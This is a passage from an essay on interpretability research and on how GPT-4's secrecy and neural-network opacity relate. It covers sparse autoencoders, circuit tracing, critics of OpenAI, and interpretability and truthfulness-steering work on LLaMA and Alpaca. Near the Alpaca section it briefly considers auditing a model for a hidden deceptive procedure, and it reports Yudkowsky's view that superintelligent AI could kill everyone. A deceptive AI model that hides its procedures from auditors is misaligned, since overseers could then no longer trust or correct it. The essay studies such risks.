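The reason is that the scoring method rarely tested a description where it was likely to fail. For each neuron, it used the five passages that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that description is wrong. But if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages will contain it is only about 0.5%. If none of them does, the mistake has no effect on the score.

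The same researchers then tested whether the neurons affected the model's behavior. For a neuron described as representing years, for example, they would give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's activation with the one it had for a different year. If the model used that neuron to keep track of the year, its answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested played the roles described.

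This counts against the descriptions, but it would also be expected if a concept involves many neurons, since changing one would then do little. Huang and colleagues suspected that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. OpenAI's next large study looked for patterns across many neurons.

### Sixteen million features of GPT-4

In June 2024, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), a study of GPT-4 itself. The researchers trained a second network to represent GPT-4's activations as combinations of features, each of which is a pattern across many neurons. They aimed to describe the activations at any moment with only a few features, and hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept that people recognise.

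The second network, a sparse autoencoder, works in two steps:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here x is the list of GPT-4's activations at one layer, and b is a constant adjustment. The table of weights W₁ turns x into a score for every feature. TopK keeps a fixed number, k, of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A second table, W₂, uses the remaining scores to build x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both tables to make x̂ as close to x as possible, without anyone specifying which concepts to find.

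In the earlier example with two neurons, a dictionary might have entries for French, law and recipes. If the activations are 2 and 1, the entry for French reproduces them exactly. If they are 3 and 3 and the network can use only one entry, it will use the entry for recipes, even when the text is a French contract. A dictionary can therefore reproduce the activations closely and still describe them incorrectly.

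The largest dictionary had 16 million features, and OpenAI trained it on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens of text, in snippets of 64 tokens each. Earlier attempts at such large dictionaries had produced many features that never became active. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of these to 7%. Some of the rest were easy to recognise, such as one that responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

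To find out how much the features missed, the researchers replaced GPT-4's real activations with the imitation, which contained only what the features had captured. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

A model trained with a tenth of the computing power may still do many of the same things as GPT-4, only less well, because extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. The result therefore does not mean that the features captured only a tenth of what GPT-4 could do. On a scale where removing the activations completely counts as 0% and the intact model counts as 100%, the imitation scored 98.2%. But Gao and colleagues distrusted this figure, because removing the activations does so much damage that even a poor imitation looks good in comparison. The comparison with a model trained with less computing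 power is more informative, because it shows that the features did not preserve whatever made GPT-4 better than that model.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reported that many features were still hard to interpret because they had no clear pattern, or became active in text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent. OpenAI also had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. It estimated that a complete map of a model like GPT-4 might need billions or trillions of features. The study covered only one layer, and even a perfect list of the concepts present there would not explain how the model had arrived at them or what it did with them afterwards.

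OpenAI still described the general problem as it had in 2023. "We don't really understand the inner workings of neural networks," the company wrote, contrasting them with cars, which engineers can assess part by part because they designed the parts. At a summit in Geneva in 2024, Sam Altman said, "We certainly have not solved interpretability," according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. His remark matches what OpenAI's researchers published that year.

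Only OpenAI could have carried out this study, because it required GPT-4's activations. The company's secrecy limited outsiders even when it was publishing research on opacity. Gao and colleagues say they used layer 8 of the small version of GPT-2, but for GPT-4 they say only that the layer was five-sixths of the way through, which doesn't reveal how many layers there are. They released working dictionaries for GPT-2, but for GPT-4 they released a website with examples of features. Outsiders can guess from those examples what a feature represents, but they can't test the guess on new text. Ilya Sutskever, who had defended OpenAI's secrecy when GPT-4 came out, co-wrote the paper.

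### Progress since then

The next step was to follow a computation from one layer to another. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, meant to find which features cause others to become active. When researchers asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers then replaced these with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The neurons in GPT-2 XL had failed this sort of test. The changed answer is good evidence that the model worked out the state first. But Anthropic said the method gave it satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

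A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by Axios that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He had an interest in saying so, since his company was investing heavily in interpretability, but the admission was also unflattering to the company's own product.

By then, researchers had worked out how models do several simple things, such as finding a relevant word earlier in a sentence or doing basic arithmetic. They were surprised to find that a model sometimes used different procedures for slightly different versions of the same task. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that the field was "well ahead of where we were five years ago".

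*Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) calls interpretability research indispensable but says that existing methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than a model's high-level abilities. Models have improved enormously since GPT-4 was released, more than three years before the paper. Methods for explaining them have improved too, but not nearly enough for a developer to determine why its model gave a particular answer to a hard question.

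One recent idea is to have language models read other models' weights. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (November 2026), the programmer Simon Willison described *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a paper by Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab. According to Willison, the paper found that leading models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could interpret and modify another model when given its weights as plain text. Willison reported some success with a much smaller model on his own laptop.

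This result is striking because the weights in such a test are the kind of bare list that people find hard to interpret. But a network has to be small for its weights to fit into a prompt. Even at one token per weight, a prompt containing GPT-3's weights would be more than half as long as the text GPT-3 was trained on. The neuron study also gives reason for caution about using one model to explain another. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and made the guesses that OpenAI used to score them, and even the best-scoring descriptions did badly when other researchers checked them.

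### Is "nobody understands it" an exaggeration?

Engineers sometimes object that people do understand neural networks. They say they wrote the training procedure and know every operation the network performs, including ordinary arithmetic such as multiplying and adding.

Some statements from 2023 about how little was known of large language models were too sweeping. CNN asked Russell whether anything was known about how they work, and he answered, "To a first approximation? No." OpenAI knew how to build and run GPT-4, and before training finished it had forecast how well the model would predict text on average. It could also calculate exactly what the model would output for any prompt, apart from the deliberate randomness in choosing words. But doing so meant running the model, which gives the answer for only one prompt at a time, whereas someone who knows that a network computes |a − b|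 knows its answer for every input.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that the designers of a network have full access to its training and may still not understand how it learns. They compare training to the complex systems that natural scientists study, which scientists may be unable to predict or explain even when they know the governing laws. In training, tiny differences in the random starting weights can grow into large differences later. Each adjustment to the weights affects the next, and the course of training also depends on the data. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be impossible to remove, because a training procedure without these properties would no longer learn in the same way.

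But their argument is mainly about how networks learn, and it does not show that the finished network must be unreadable. It is very hard to predict how a die will land, but easy to read the number afterward. Likewise, a chaotic learning process could produce a network that computes something as simple as a distance.

The training procedure offers only a limited guarantee. It adjusts the weights until the network does well on the training data, and more than one rule may do equally well. Suppose someone trains the small network from the start of this section to compute distances, but a is larger than b in every example. The correct weights, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, would give a perfect score. So would 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0, which leaves out the second neuron. But when a is 3 and b is 7, the first network outputs 4 and the second outputs 0.

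Something similar has happened with much larger networks. Russell told the Senate about his group's research on Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with a legal but unusual style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. The programs had evidently learned something other than what their results suggested, and their developers had not discovered this from knowing the mathematics. Anyone can tell which rule the small network has learned by looking at its last weight, but OpenAI had no comparable way to check GPT-4.

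## Which 2023 critics joined the two complaints, and which of their inferences hold?

In 2023, William Falcon, Sasha Luccioni and Gary Marcus objected mainly to OpenAI's secrecy. The journal *Nature*, in an article that July, and the signatories of an open letter calling for a pause in AI training were more concerned that nobody understood the networks. Ben Schmidt and a group of academics led by Emanuele La Malfa made both complaints together. Few of these critics confused the two, but readers could easily draw faulty conclusions from what they wrote. Readers could also build a sound argument connecting the two complaints from what Schmidt wrote.

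### Critics of secrecy

In an interview with VentureBeat the day after GPT-4's release, Falcon accepted that a company had every right to stop others copying its models. He objected that OpenAI had published something that looked like an academic paper but gave readers no way to check its results. He said people are skeptical when a company simply announces that its product is ten times faster than a rival's, whereas OpenAI was "masquerading as research".

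He compared GPT-4 to fried chicken made to a secret recipe. Everyone in the field knew the basic method, a Transformer with training on human feedback, but OpenAI had added an ingredient that outsiders couldn't identify, perhaps a new technique or just different data. He said Anthropic had replicated many of OpenAI's earlier results because it knew the recipe. This complaint is only about secrecy. A laboratory with the full recipe could reproduce GPT-4, but nobody would be able to interpret the copy either.

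Luccioni made a similar complaint in Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023), a news article from the same week. Nature reported that she called closed models "dead-ends in science" because only OpenAI could build on its own research. "You don't know what the data is. So you can't improve it," she said. She also said that nothing could stop models like GPT-4 from making things up, because they are built to predict the next word. That criticism is about the technology and would apply equally to a model whose developer published everything.

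The article describes scientists as frustrated by OpenAI's secrecy over the training data and "how it actually works". The last phrase could mean the architecture, which OpenAI knew and withheld, or how the network arrives at its answers, about which OpenAI had very little to withhold. The surrounding discussion of "engineering" suggests the architecture, though not conclusively.

The article also paraphrases Luccioni as explaining that, without GPT-4's code, nobody could see where a bias had come from or remedy it. People would have learned little about GPT-4's biases from its code alone, because a language model's code mainly specifies how to do the arithmetic and how to adjust the weights, and the same code can produce very different biases from different data. The inference would hold for ordinary software, where a programmer can find and delete a rule that treats women worse than men.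 It would be unfair to blame Luccioni for a journalist's paraphrase, though, especially when her own words were about the data.

Gary Marcus (2023), an AI researcher and professor emeritus at New York University, published *The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?* the day after Microsoft released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, the paper by Bubeck and his colleagues. He called the Microsoft paper a press release and argued that its central claim, that GPT-4 had attained a form of general intelligence, could not be seriously tested because scientists had no access to the training data. He wrote that he wouldn't expect Coca-Cola to reveal its formula, but that he would want public hearings if a new formula could end democracy or give people fatal medical advice.

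Marcus also wanted to know about the training data because the computer scientist Ernest Davis had told him that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to it. Suppose a researcher invents a puzzle to see whether GPT-4 can handle something new, GPT-4 fails, and OpenAI trains the next version on that conversation. If the new version solves the puzzle, the researcher can't tell whether it has become better at reasoning or has merely seen the puzzle before. The researcher could invent another puzzle, but it would have the same problem once someone had tried it on the model.

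### Critics of opacity

The open letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, had collected 27,565 signatures by early May. The signatories called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They warned that companies were racing to build digital minds that "not even their creators" could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and called these systems "black-box models".

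The letter's "black box" cannot mean corporate secrecy, because the letter says that even the creators of these systems cannot understand them. The signatories wanted developers to make AI systems "interpretable" and "transparent", which they listed as separate aims. They also wanted independent experts to audit a shared set of safety rules, which would ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not ask OpenAI to publish GPT-4's size or training data.

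It is hard to see how the auditors could have established that. If a system's creators cannot understand or predict it, outside experts with the same access will have the same trouble. They could test it, but tests give limited assurance about situations unlike the ones tested. The letter supports its standard with an OECD principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", but that requirement is much weaker, since a car can meet it and still have accidents.

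Marcus signed the letter too, so he evidently shared both concerns, although his essay was mostly about secrecy. His signature is slightly awkward because he thought nobody could properly check the claims in OpenAI's report and the Microsoft paper, and the letter cites both as evidence that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.

In July, Nature's *ChatGPT is a black box* (2023) used the phrase in the same sense as the letter. According to the article, the reasons for language models' behaviour are often unknown "even to their own creators", because much of that behaviour emerges from training rather than being programmed. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, compared understanding them to investigating an "alien intelligence". The article called for more systematic tests because GPT-4 had done very well on some exams, but small changes to the wording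 of a question could lead such models to answer incorrectly.

*Nature* had therefore published both complaints within about four months. In March its reporters described a company that would not share what it knew, and in July the journal described a technology that its makers did not understand. Each article makes sense by itself, but someone who read only that GPT-4 was "cloaked in secrecy" and ChatGPT was a "black box" might well have thought both phrases described the same problem.

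### Critics who combined the two

Schmidt posted a thread on Twitter on the day of GPT-4's release. In the version on his website, *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), he described neural networks as "notoriously black boxes" and said their inscrutability was one of the most important questions about whether and where to use them. He then accused OpenAI of setting a standard that would "extend that mystery farther".

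Schmidt's use of "extend" shows that he thought the networks were already mysterious before OpenAI withheld anything, so he was not blaming the company for their opacity. He was saying that people who already couldn't understand the network would now also know less about its origins. "That mystery" conflates these two kinds of ignorance, but the rest of the thread makes clear that he wanted OpenAI to say what was in the training data.

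In *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) examined models that companies run on their own computers and customers use over the internet. They argued that the restrictions on access, "combined with their black-box nature", conflict with the public's need to understand, trust and control these models. They noted that some of the problems were separate from existing concerns about language models, but that offering a model only as a service generally made the existing concerns worse or harder to assess.

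The critics give good examples of how secrecy makes opacity worse. A company can replace its model and withdraw the old version with little notice, and then nobody can repeat experiments on that version. Outsiders also cannot use any method of explanation that requires the model's weights or activations. They can ask the model to explain itself, but it processes that request like any other prompt. Secrecy therefore keeps most researchers from studying the leading models with the best tools they have.

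La Malfa and colleagues are less careful in one passage. They describe a model as "self-explaining" if people can inspect and interpret how it reaches a decision, and they point out that language models offered as a service are not self-explaining. But language models that anyone can download are not self-explaining either. The paper elsewhere calls downloadable models "inspectable", which is true, since anyone who has the weights can record the activations. La Malfa and colleagues do not claim that downloading a model makes it possible to understand its decisions, but a hurried reader could easily conclude this from their contrast between the two groups of models.

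### Would disclosure have allowed people to verify the claims?

If people cannot verify a claim about GPT-4 because OpenAI is keeping information secret, they may still be unable to verify it after OpenAI publishes that information. Disclosure is necessary in this case but may not be sufficient, because another obstacle could remain.

Falcon told VentureBeat that GPT-4 was "really hard to audit" and compared it to a bank that did not belong to FINRA, the organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. The comparison holds for OpenAI's records of what data it bought and how many chips it used, which an auditor could read like a bank's books, but not for GPT-4's weights, which no auditor could read even if OpenAI released them.

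The inference works better for some claims than for others. ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement* reports that Arthur Spirling, a political and data scientist at New York University, objected that companies do not disclose their models "for independent inspection or verification", that nobody knows which documents the models were trained on, and that the companies might change the data at any time. He was worried about whether researchers could reproduce one another's results. A copy of the weights is nearly enough for that, because a researcher who has one can run exactly the same model next year and check that it gives the same answer, without understanding why it gives that answer.

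Marcus wrote in his essay that nobody could test the claim about general intelligence because the training data were secret. But he had earlier objected that the claim was "entirely open to interpretation", and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete general intelligence. If that objection is right, publishing the data would not have made the claim testable. Scientists could have searched the data for the test questions and discounted any they found, but they would still have had to agree on what general intelligence is and what result would count against the claim.

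Marcus ended by demanding transparency and saying that, without it, people must consider shutting the projects down. He never wrote that transparency would be enough, and the letter he signed asked for a great deal more. One can fairly say only that he gave the missing data as the reason the claim was untestable, although his own essay contained another reason that disclosure would not have removed.

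Some claims can be checked without disclosure. Falcon said there was "no way to validate" OpenAI's benchmark results. That was largely true of the base model's results, but anyone who could query the released model could repeat the exams. Even a complete copy of GPT-4, however, would not by itself have confirmed an alignment claim. The argument that secrecy makes disclosure valuable is strongest for provenance claims, such as which books OpenAI used, because the withheld information would answer the question directly.

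### Did insiders know what outsiders did not?

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 also doesn't show that the company understood how the model worked. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) compares chatbots to magic, because the user makes a wish and receives the result with no explanation of the trick. A stage magician knows how the trick works, and OpenAI likewise knew GPT-4's size when it declined to state it. But its engineers generally could not explain why the model had given a particular answer, even though they could examine it more closely than outsiders could.

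Marcus came close to drawing this conclusion. He wrote that Microsoft and OpenAI, by excluding scientists from any serious insight into the models, had left "those two companies alone" in a position to do anything about the risks. But he evidently did not think that insiders had the answers. In the same paragraph he complained that the companies had "no clear measure" of how safe their systems were or how to constrain them, and in the next that they had not sketched serious solutions to the problems they had identified.

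Marcus's sentence makes more sense as a claim about power. Unlike outside scientists, OpenAI could retrain GPT-4, restrict its use or withdraw it. But "alone" is an exaggeration, because governments can hold public hearings and close projects without understanding a network. Marcus himself wanted hearings and was prepared to consider closing the projects.

What a government can achieve by questioning insiders also depends on what they know. A legislature that orders OpenAI to state how many weights GPT-4 has will get an answer, but if it asks what goals the model has acquired, honest engineers can only describe their tests and say what they suspect.

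The same distinction affects how far to trust a company's assurances. Schmidt summarised OpenAI's position as a combination of "trust us" and "fine-tuning will fix it all" (fine-tuning is further training of the base model). An honest employee's statement that the training data did not include a certain exam deserves considerable weight, because the employee can search the data. But the same employee cannot look up how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried, so an assurance that it will behave well deserves only as much trust as the evidence supports. Working at OpenAI does give a person more opportunities to gather that evidence.

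### Does opacity make disclosure pointless?

None of the critics discussed so far made the opposite argument, that disclosure is useless because nobody can understand the model anyway. Stuart Russell came closest when he told CNN that transparency "wouldn't matter", but he was talking about the weights, and his point does not extend to everything OpenAI withheld.

People don't have to interpret a network to search its training data for a novel or an exam question, or to learn how much electricity the training used. Similarly, scientists only partly understand how general anaesthetics affect the brain, but doctors still want to know exactly what is in the syringe, because a patient may be allergic to it.

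Even for the weights, the conclusion is too strong, because it assumes the science will not improve. Interpretability researchers told Quanta Magazine in 2025 about several discouraging discoveries, but many of them remained cautiously optimistic. "It is possible to make progress," said Martin Wattenberg. Researchers make that progress by experimenting on weights and activations, so if companies keep the weights of the most capable models secret, only their employees and chosen partners can do this work on those models. Since nobody can yet read the weights, there is reason to let more researchers study them, though the commercial and safety reasons for secrecy may still be stronger.

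### Why opacity makes the training data more valuable

Schmidt's thread suggests a better way to connect the two complaints. He pointed out that research on machine-learning datasets had repeatedly found that problems in the training data affect a model's output. People need to know a model's biases to decide where not to use it. They can't look for those biases by reading the network, so they have to rely on other evidence, and the training data are one of the few sources. Secrecy about the data therefore makes biases harder to find when the model is opaque than it would if people could read the network.

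Nobody can look up a rule in GPT-4 the way they can in a readable model such as the CORELS rule list. Anyone who reads that list can see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. They don't need the Florida records to see this, though they would need some records to find out how often the prediction is right.

The small network that computes distances makes the argument more exact. Suppose a company trained it only on examples where a was larger than b, and the network learned the faulty weights, which give 0 whenever b is larger. Suppose also that b is larger in only one in a thousand of the inputs customers normally send.

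A tester who has only query access and tries 100 typical inputs will probably miss the fault. The chance of finding it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or a little under 10%. If the company tells the tester that a was larger in every training example, the tester will naturally try an example where b is larger, and will find the fault with one query. Someone who can read the network has no need of either method, because the last weight is zero and the second neuron therefore has no effect on the output.

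So the description of the data is extremely useful for finding this fault, but only if people can't read the network. Schmidt's comparison with a self-driving car that has never been trained in snow relies on the same reasoning. If engineers could tell from the car's software how it would behave on an icy road, they wouldn't need to ask where it had been trained. Because they can't, they can use a gap in the training data to decide what to test.

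A tester who knows the training data can tell where a fault is likely, but still has to run a test to find out whether it exists, because the small network might have learned the correct weights from the same lopsided examples. The inference from data to behaviour is even weaker for GPT-4, because later training on human feedback also changed how the model behaved.

Schmidt overstated his case when he wrote that OpenAI's choices made it "impossible" to know what biases GPT-4 had. An outsider can ask it to write a thousand job references for people with men's names and a thousand for people with women's names, and compare them. Those choices do deprive outsiders of guidance about which of many possible biases to look for, and a tester who doesn't think to compare men's and women's references won't discover that they differ.

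Schmidt had evidence that even a partial description of the training data helps. OpenAI had disclosed that it chose web pages for GPT-2 by using upvotes on Reddit, which was enough for others to build an approximate copy of the dataset, called OpenWebText. Schmidt's company made a searchable map of the copy, and he reported that it was very easy to find awful material in it. For GPT-3, OpenAI used its Reddit-based collection as a standard for filtering a much larger archive of web pages. Schmidt's company mapped a reproduction of that as well, but he could not tell whether OpenAI had removed the worst of what he found, and he told his readers that they didn't know either. With GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose enough for anyone to attempt a reproduction.

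Luccioni's remark that people cannot improve a model without knowing its data is also more convincing in this light. A programmer can fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty line, but a neural network has no such line, so developers usually change its behaviour by changing what it is trained on. Knowing the data would have helped outsiders suggest changes to GPT-4, but they still could not have made those changes themselves, because they did not have its weights and most could not afford to train a similar model from scratch.

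Falcon and Schmidt wanted quite different things, though journalists quoted them side by side. At the end of his interview, Falcon advised companies to worry less about keeping their models closed and more about the quality of their data "being the thing that you defend". He was prepared to let OpenAI protect its data, which Schmidt most wanted it to publish. This fits their aims, since Falcon wanted other researchers to be able to use and test new methods, while Schmidt wanted people to know where a particular model was likely to fail. Schmidt's request is probably more useful to someone worried about opacity, because many models with different faults can share the same training method.

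### Yudkowsky's defence of secrecy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on superintelligent AI, separated the two complaints. In his Lex Fridman Podcast episode of 30 March 2023, he argued that nobody knew what was going on inside GPT-4, but he approved of OpenAI's decision not to reveal its architecture.

These views are compatible because an architecture is much more useful for building a model than for understanding how it thinks. Yudkowsky believed that AI systems much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, and that nobody was close to knowing how to prevent it. If so, publishing GPT-4's design would help more companies build dangerous systems sooner without helping them make the systems safe. He wanted secrecy partly because the networks were opaque, and he did not want more people building things that none of them understood.

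Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* the day before had made the argument about opacity more fully. In a passage that Futurism quoted, he wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that it would require precision, preparation, new scientific insights, and probably AI systems that did not consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". The pause letter's signatories hoped that developers could make their existing systems interpretable. Yudkowsky went further, doubting that anyone should use systems of this kind to create something much smarter than people.

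Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little, though he thought a six-month pause would be better than none. He wanted governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that companies use to train the most powerful models. A company that published everything about its next model but kept training it would not meet this demand.

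Yudkowsky's position depends on the claim that disclosure would do more to speed up dangerous AI than to make it safer. Someone who expects the main harms to come from biased or unreliable models already in use will have more sympathy with Schmidt. Yudkowsky and Schmidt could still agree on some things, because Schmidt mainly asked for information about the training data, while Yudkowsky defended keeping the architecture secret on the podcast. OpenAI could have described its data in enough detail for people to look for likely faults while withholding the design. That would have given competitors some help, and Yudkowsky might have opposed it for that reason. But his objection would then be that the information was too useful to the wrong people, which is nearly the opposite of saying that disclosure is pointless because nobody can understand the model.

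## What did Meta's release of LLaMA's weights let outsiders check?

On 24 February 2023, eighteen days before OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta announced LLaMA and invited researchers to apply for a copy of its weights. The release gives some idea of what outsiders could have checked if they had also had GPT-4's weights. Researchers with LLaMA's weights could check the model's size and test scores, and within a few months one group had worked out part of how a modified version did a simple task. But nobody used the weights to establish how the model would behave in general.

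### What Meta disclosed

LLaMA is a family of four base models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The paper *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the number and width of the layers in each, the training settings, and the amount of training text, which was 1 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 1.4 trillion for the two larger ones. Meta trained the largest on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips, each of which processed about 380 tokens a second. At that rate, 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 21 days, or 1.02 million chip-hours, which agrees with the 1,022,362 chip-hours the paper reports. GPT-3's figures were also consistent with each other.

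The paper also lists the sources of the training text:

| Source | Share of training text |
|---|---|
| CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages | 67% |
| C4, a public collection of filtered web pages | 15% |
| Computer code from GitHub | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia, in 20 languages | 4.5% |
| Books | 4.5% |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 2% |

Some of the books in LLaMA's training data came from Project Gutenberg, which collects books in the public domain. The rest came from Books3, a collection of mostly copyrighted books. The LLaMA paper named both sources, whereas Sutskever did not reply when a journalist asked whether GPT-4's data included pirated material.

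Meta did not release the assembled text, its training code, or copies of the models saved partway through training. Without the text, outsiders could not check whether a particular web page was in the data, because Meta's filters had discarded many pages. One filter kept only pages resembling those Wikipedia cites as references. Meta's description was still detailed enough for other developers to assemble a similar public dataset, RedPajama. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2024) includes a model trained on that dataset, Open-LLaMA, which its makers intended as an open reproduction of LLaMA. Such a reproduction shows that the method Meta described works, but not that Meta followed it exactly.

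Meta also chose who received the weights. According to Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it reviewed applications case by case and licensed the model only for noncommercial research. Meta said that restricted access to large models had limited researchers' ability to understand "how and why" they work. It therefore presented the release partly as a remedy for the opacity of neural networks themselves.

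The restrictions on LLaMA lasted only until early March, when a member of the internet forum 4chan posted a file that let anyone download the weights. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. The leak added nothing to what Meta had said about the training data.

*Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak, noted the irony that people with bad intentions would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers would obey Meta's terms. Stanford researchers had just made Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, and were withholding its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

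### Checking the size and the scores

Some of Meta's claims were easy to confirm. Anyone with the file could count the weights and layers. They could also run the same tests Meta had run and compare the results.

One of these was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, including one about what scholars once believed about the shape of the Earth. A model could avoid false answers by replying "I have no comment" every time, so the main score combines truthfulness with informativeness. Meta's team reported that the smallest LLaMA answered 33% of the questions truthfully and had a combined score of 29%. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran the test themselves for *Inference-Time Intervention* and got 31.6% and 30.5%. The differences are small enough that they hardly matter, so this is a good example of outsiders verifying a performance claim.

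Yet both teams needed a secret model to score the answers. The usual scoring models for TruthfulQA are specially trained versions of GPT-3, which ran on OpenAI's computers. Li's team also scored some answers by hand and found that the automatic scores slightly overstated how truthful the answers were.

An outsider could have repeated the test just by querying the model. The weights matter more for finding out how a model produces its answers.

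### How Alpaca compares prices

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, tried to find this out for one task. They used Alpaca, which the Stanford team had made by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of following instructions. The researchers gave it an amount and a price range, such as $3.50 and $1.30 to $8.55, and told it to say yes if the amount was within the range and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

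The researchers considered four procedures that Alpaca might be using. It might check whether the amount is above the lower limit and store the result, or it might do this for both limits. It might find the middle of the range and measure how far the amount is from it, or it might treat the range as a single unit and check the amount against that. All four always give the right answer, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell which one the model uses.

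To tell them apart, the researchers copied part of Alpaca's activations from one prompt into another. Suppose the first prompt has a range of $2 to $8 and an amount of $5, so the answer is yes. The second has a range of $4 to $9 and an amount of $3, which is below the lower limit. If some part of the activations records whether the amount is above the lower limit, copying that part from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to no.

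The prediction is different if Alpaca uses the middle of the range. If the researchers copy the middle of the second range, $6.50, into the first prompt, the $5 amount will be $1.50 away from it. That is less than $3, half the width of the first range, so the answer should still be yes.

Nobody knew in advance which part of the activations to copy, so for each procedure a computer searched several layers for a pattern across many neurons that, when copied, gave the predicted answers. The table shows how often the predictions were right at the best place in the network, and roughly how often they would be right with random patterns.

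| What Alpaca might record | Correct predictions | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The middle of the range | 70% | 60% |
| The range as a single unit | 72% | 60% |

Checking the limits explains Alpaca's behaviour much better than the other two procedures do. The patterns also worked in new conditions. When the researchers found a pattern using one price range and tested it on another, the predictions were right 95% of the time. They were right 83% of the time when unrelated text came before the instruction, and also 83% of the time when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no.

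Those further tests were essential because a search for a pattern may find one by luck. Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a LLaMA network with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not do the task. At best, the predictions were right 69% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would score about the same, but 69% could still mislead someone who expected a useless network to score zero. The patterns from the random network failed completely in the new conditions. The researchers warned that very large models might be more prone to such accidental findings.

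This was real progress in reading a network with billions of weights, but it explained only part of what Alpaca did on one task. It did not explain how the network compares two amounts, and it did not fully explain Alpaca's mistakes. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the predictions based on checking both limits were still right 71% of the time, so the model may have been using the same procedure and going wrong at a later step. The researchers had also made the task easier by keeping every amount below $10 and the width of each range between $2.50 and $7.50, because Alpaca made too many errors outside those widths.

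This method would be much harder to use for checking an alignment claim. Like the coarser tools that Bowman described, it works only if researchers know what to look for. Even then, as Wu and colleagues point out, failing to find a procedure doesn't prove that it is absent. An auditor who searched for a deceptive procedure and found nothing would have some evidence against deception, but could not rule it out.

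### Shifting a model towards true answers

Besides running TruthfulQA on LLaMA, Li's team used the released weights to try to make the model's answers more truthful by changing its activations while it generated text.

They concentrated on attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The smallest LLaMA has 1,024 of them. The researchers gave the model questions from TruthfulQA with true and false answers attached, recorded each head's activations, and trained a simple classifier to predict from those activations whether the answer was true. For many heads, the classifier did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, but for the best head it was right 83.3% of the time.

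They then picked the 48 most informative heads and shifted their activations:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is the list of activations from one head, and θ is the direction from the average activations for false answers to the average for true ones. σ measures how much the activations normally vary in that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift. If a head had only two activations, and θ were (0.6, 0.8), σ were 0.2 and α were 15, the shift would add 1.8 to the first activation and 2.4 to the second.

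On TruthfulQA, this raised Alpaca's combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The smallest LLaMA's score rose from 30.5% to 43.5% when the researchers used only 5% of the questions to choose the heads and directions. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained on conversations users shared, went from 51.5% to 74.0%.

These are large improvements, but they depend partly on how one measures truthfulness. Another version of the test checks whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. On that version, Alpaca improved only from 27.8% to 31.9%, and LLaMA from 25.7% to 25.9%. The researchers also tried putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead of shifting the activations, which anyone with query access could do. LLaMA's combined score was then 49.5%, higher than with the shift.

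The shift also helped a little on tests it was not designed for. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. So the benefit was probably not specific to TruthfulQA. But a stronger shift made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, so users of the method have to balance truthfulness against helpfulness.

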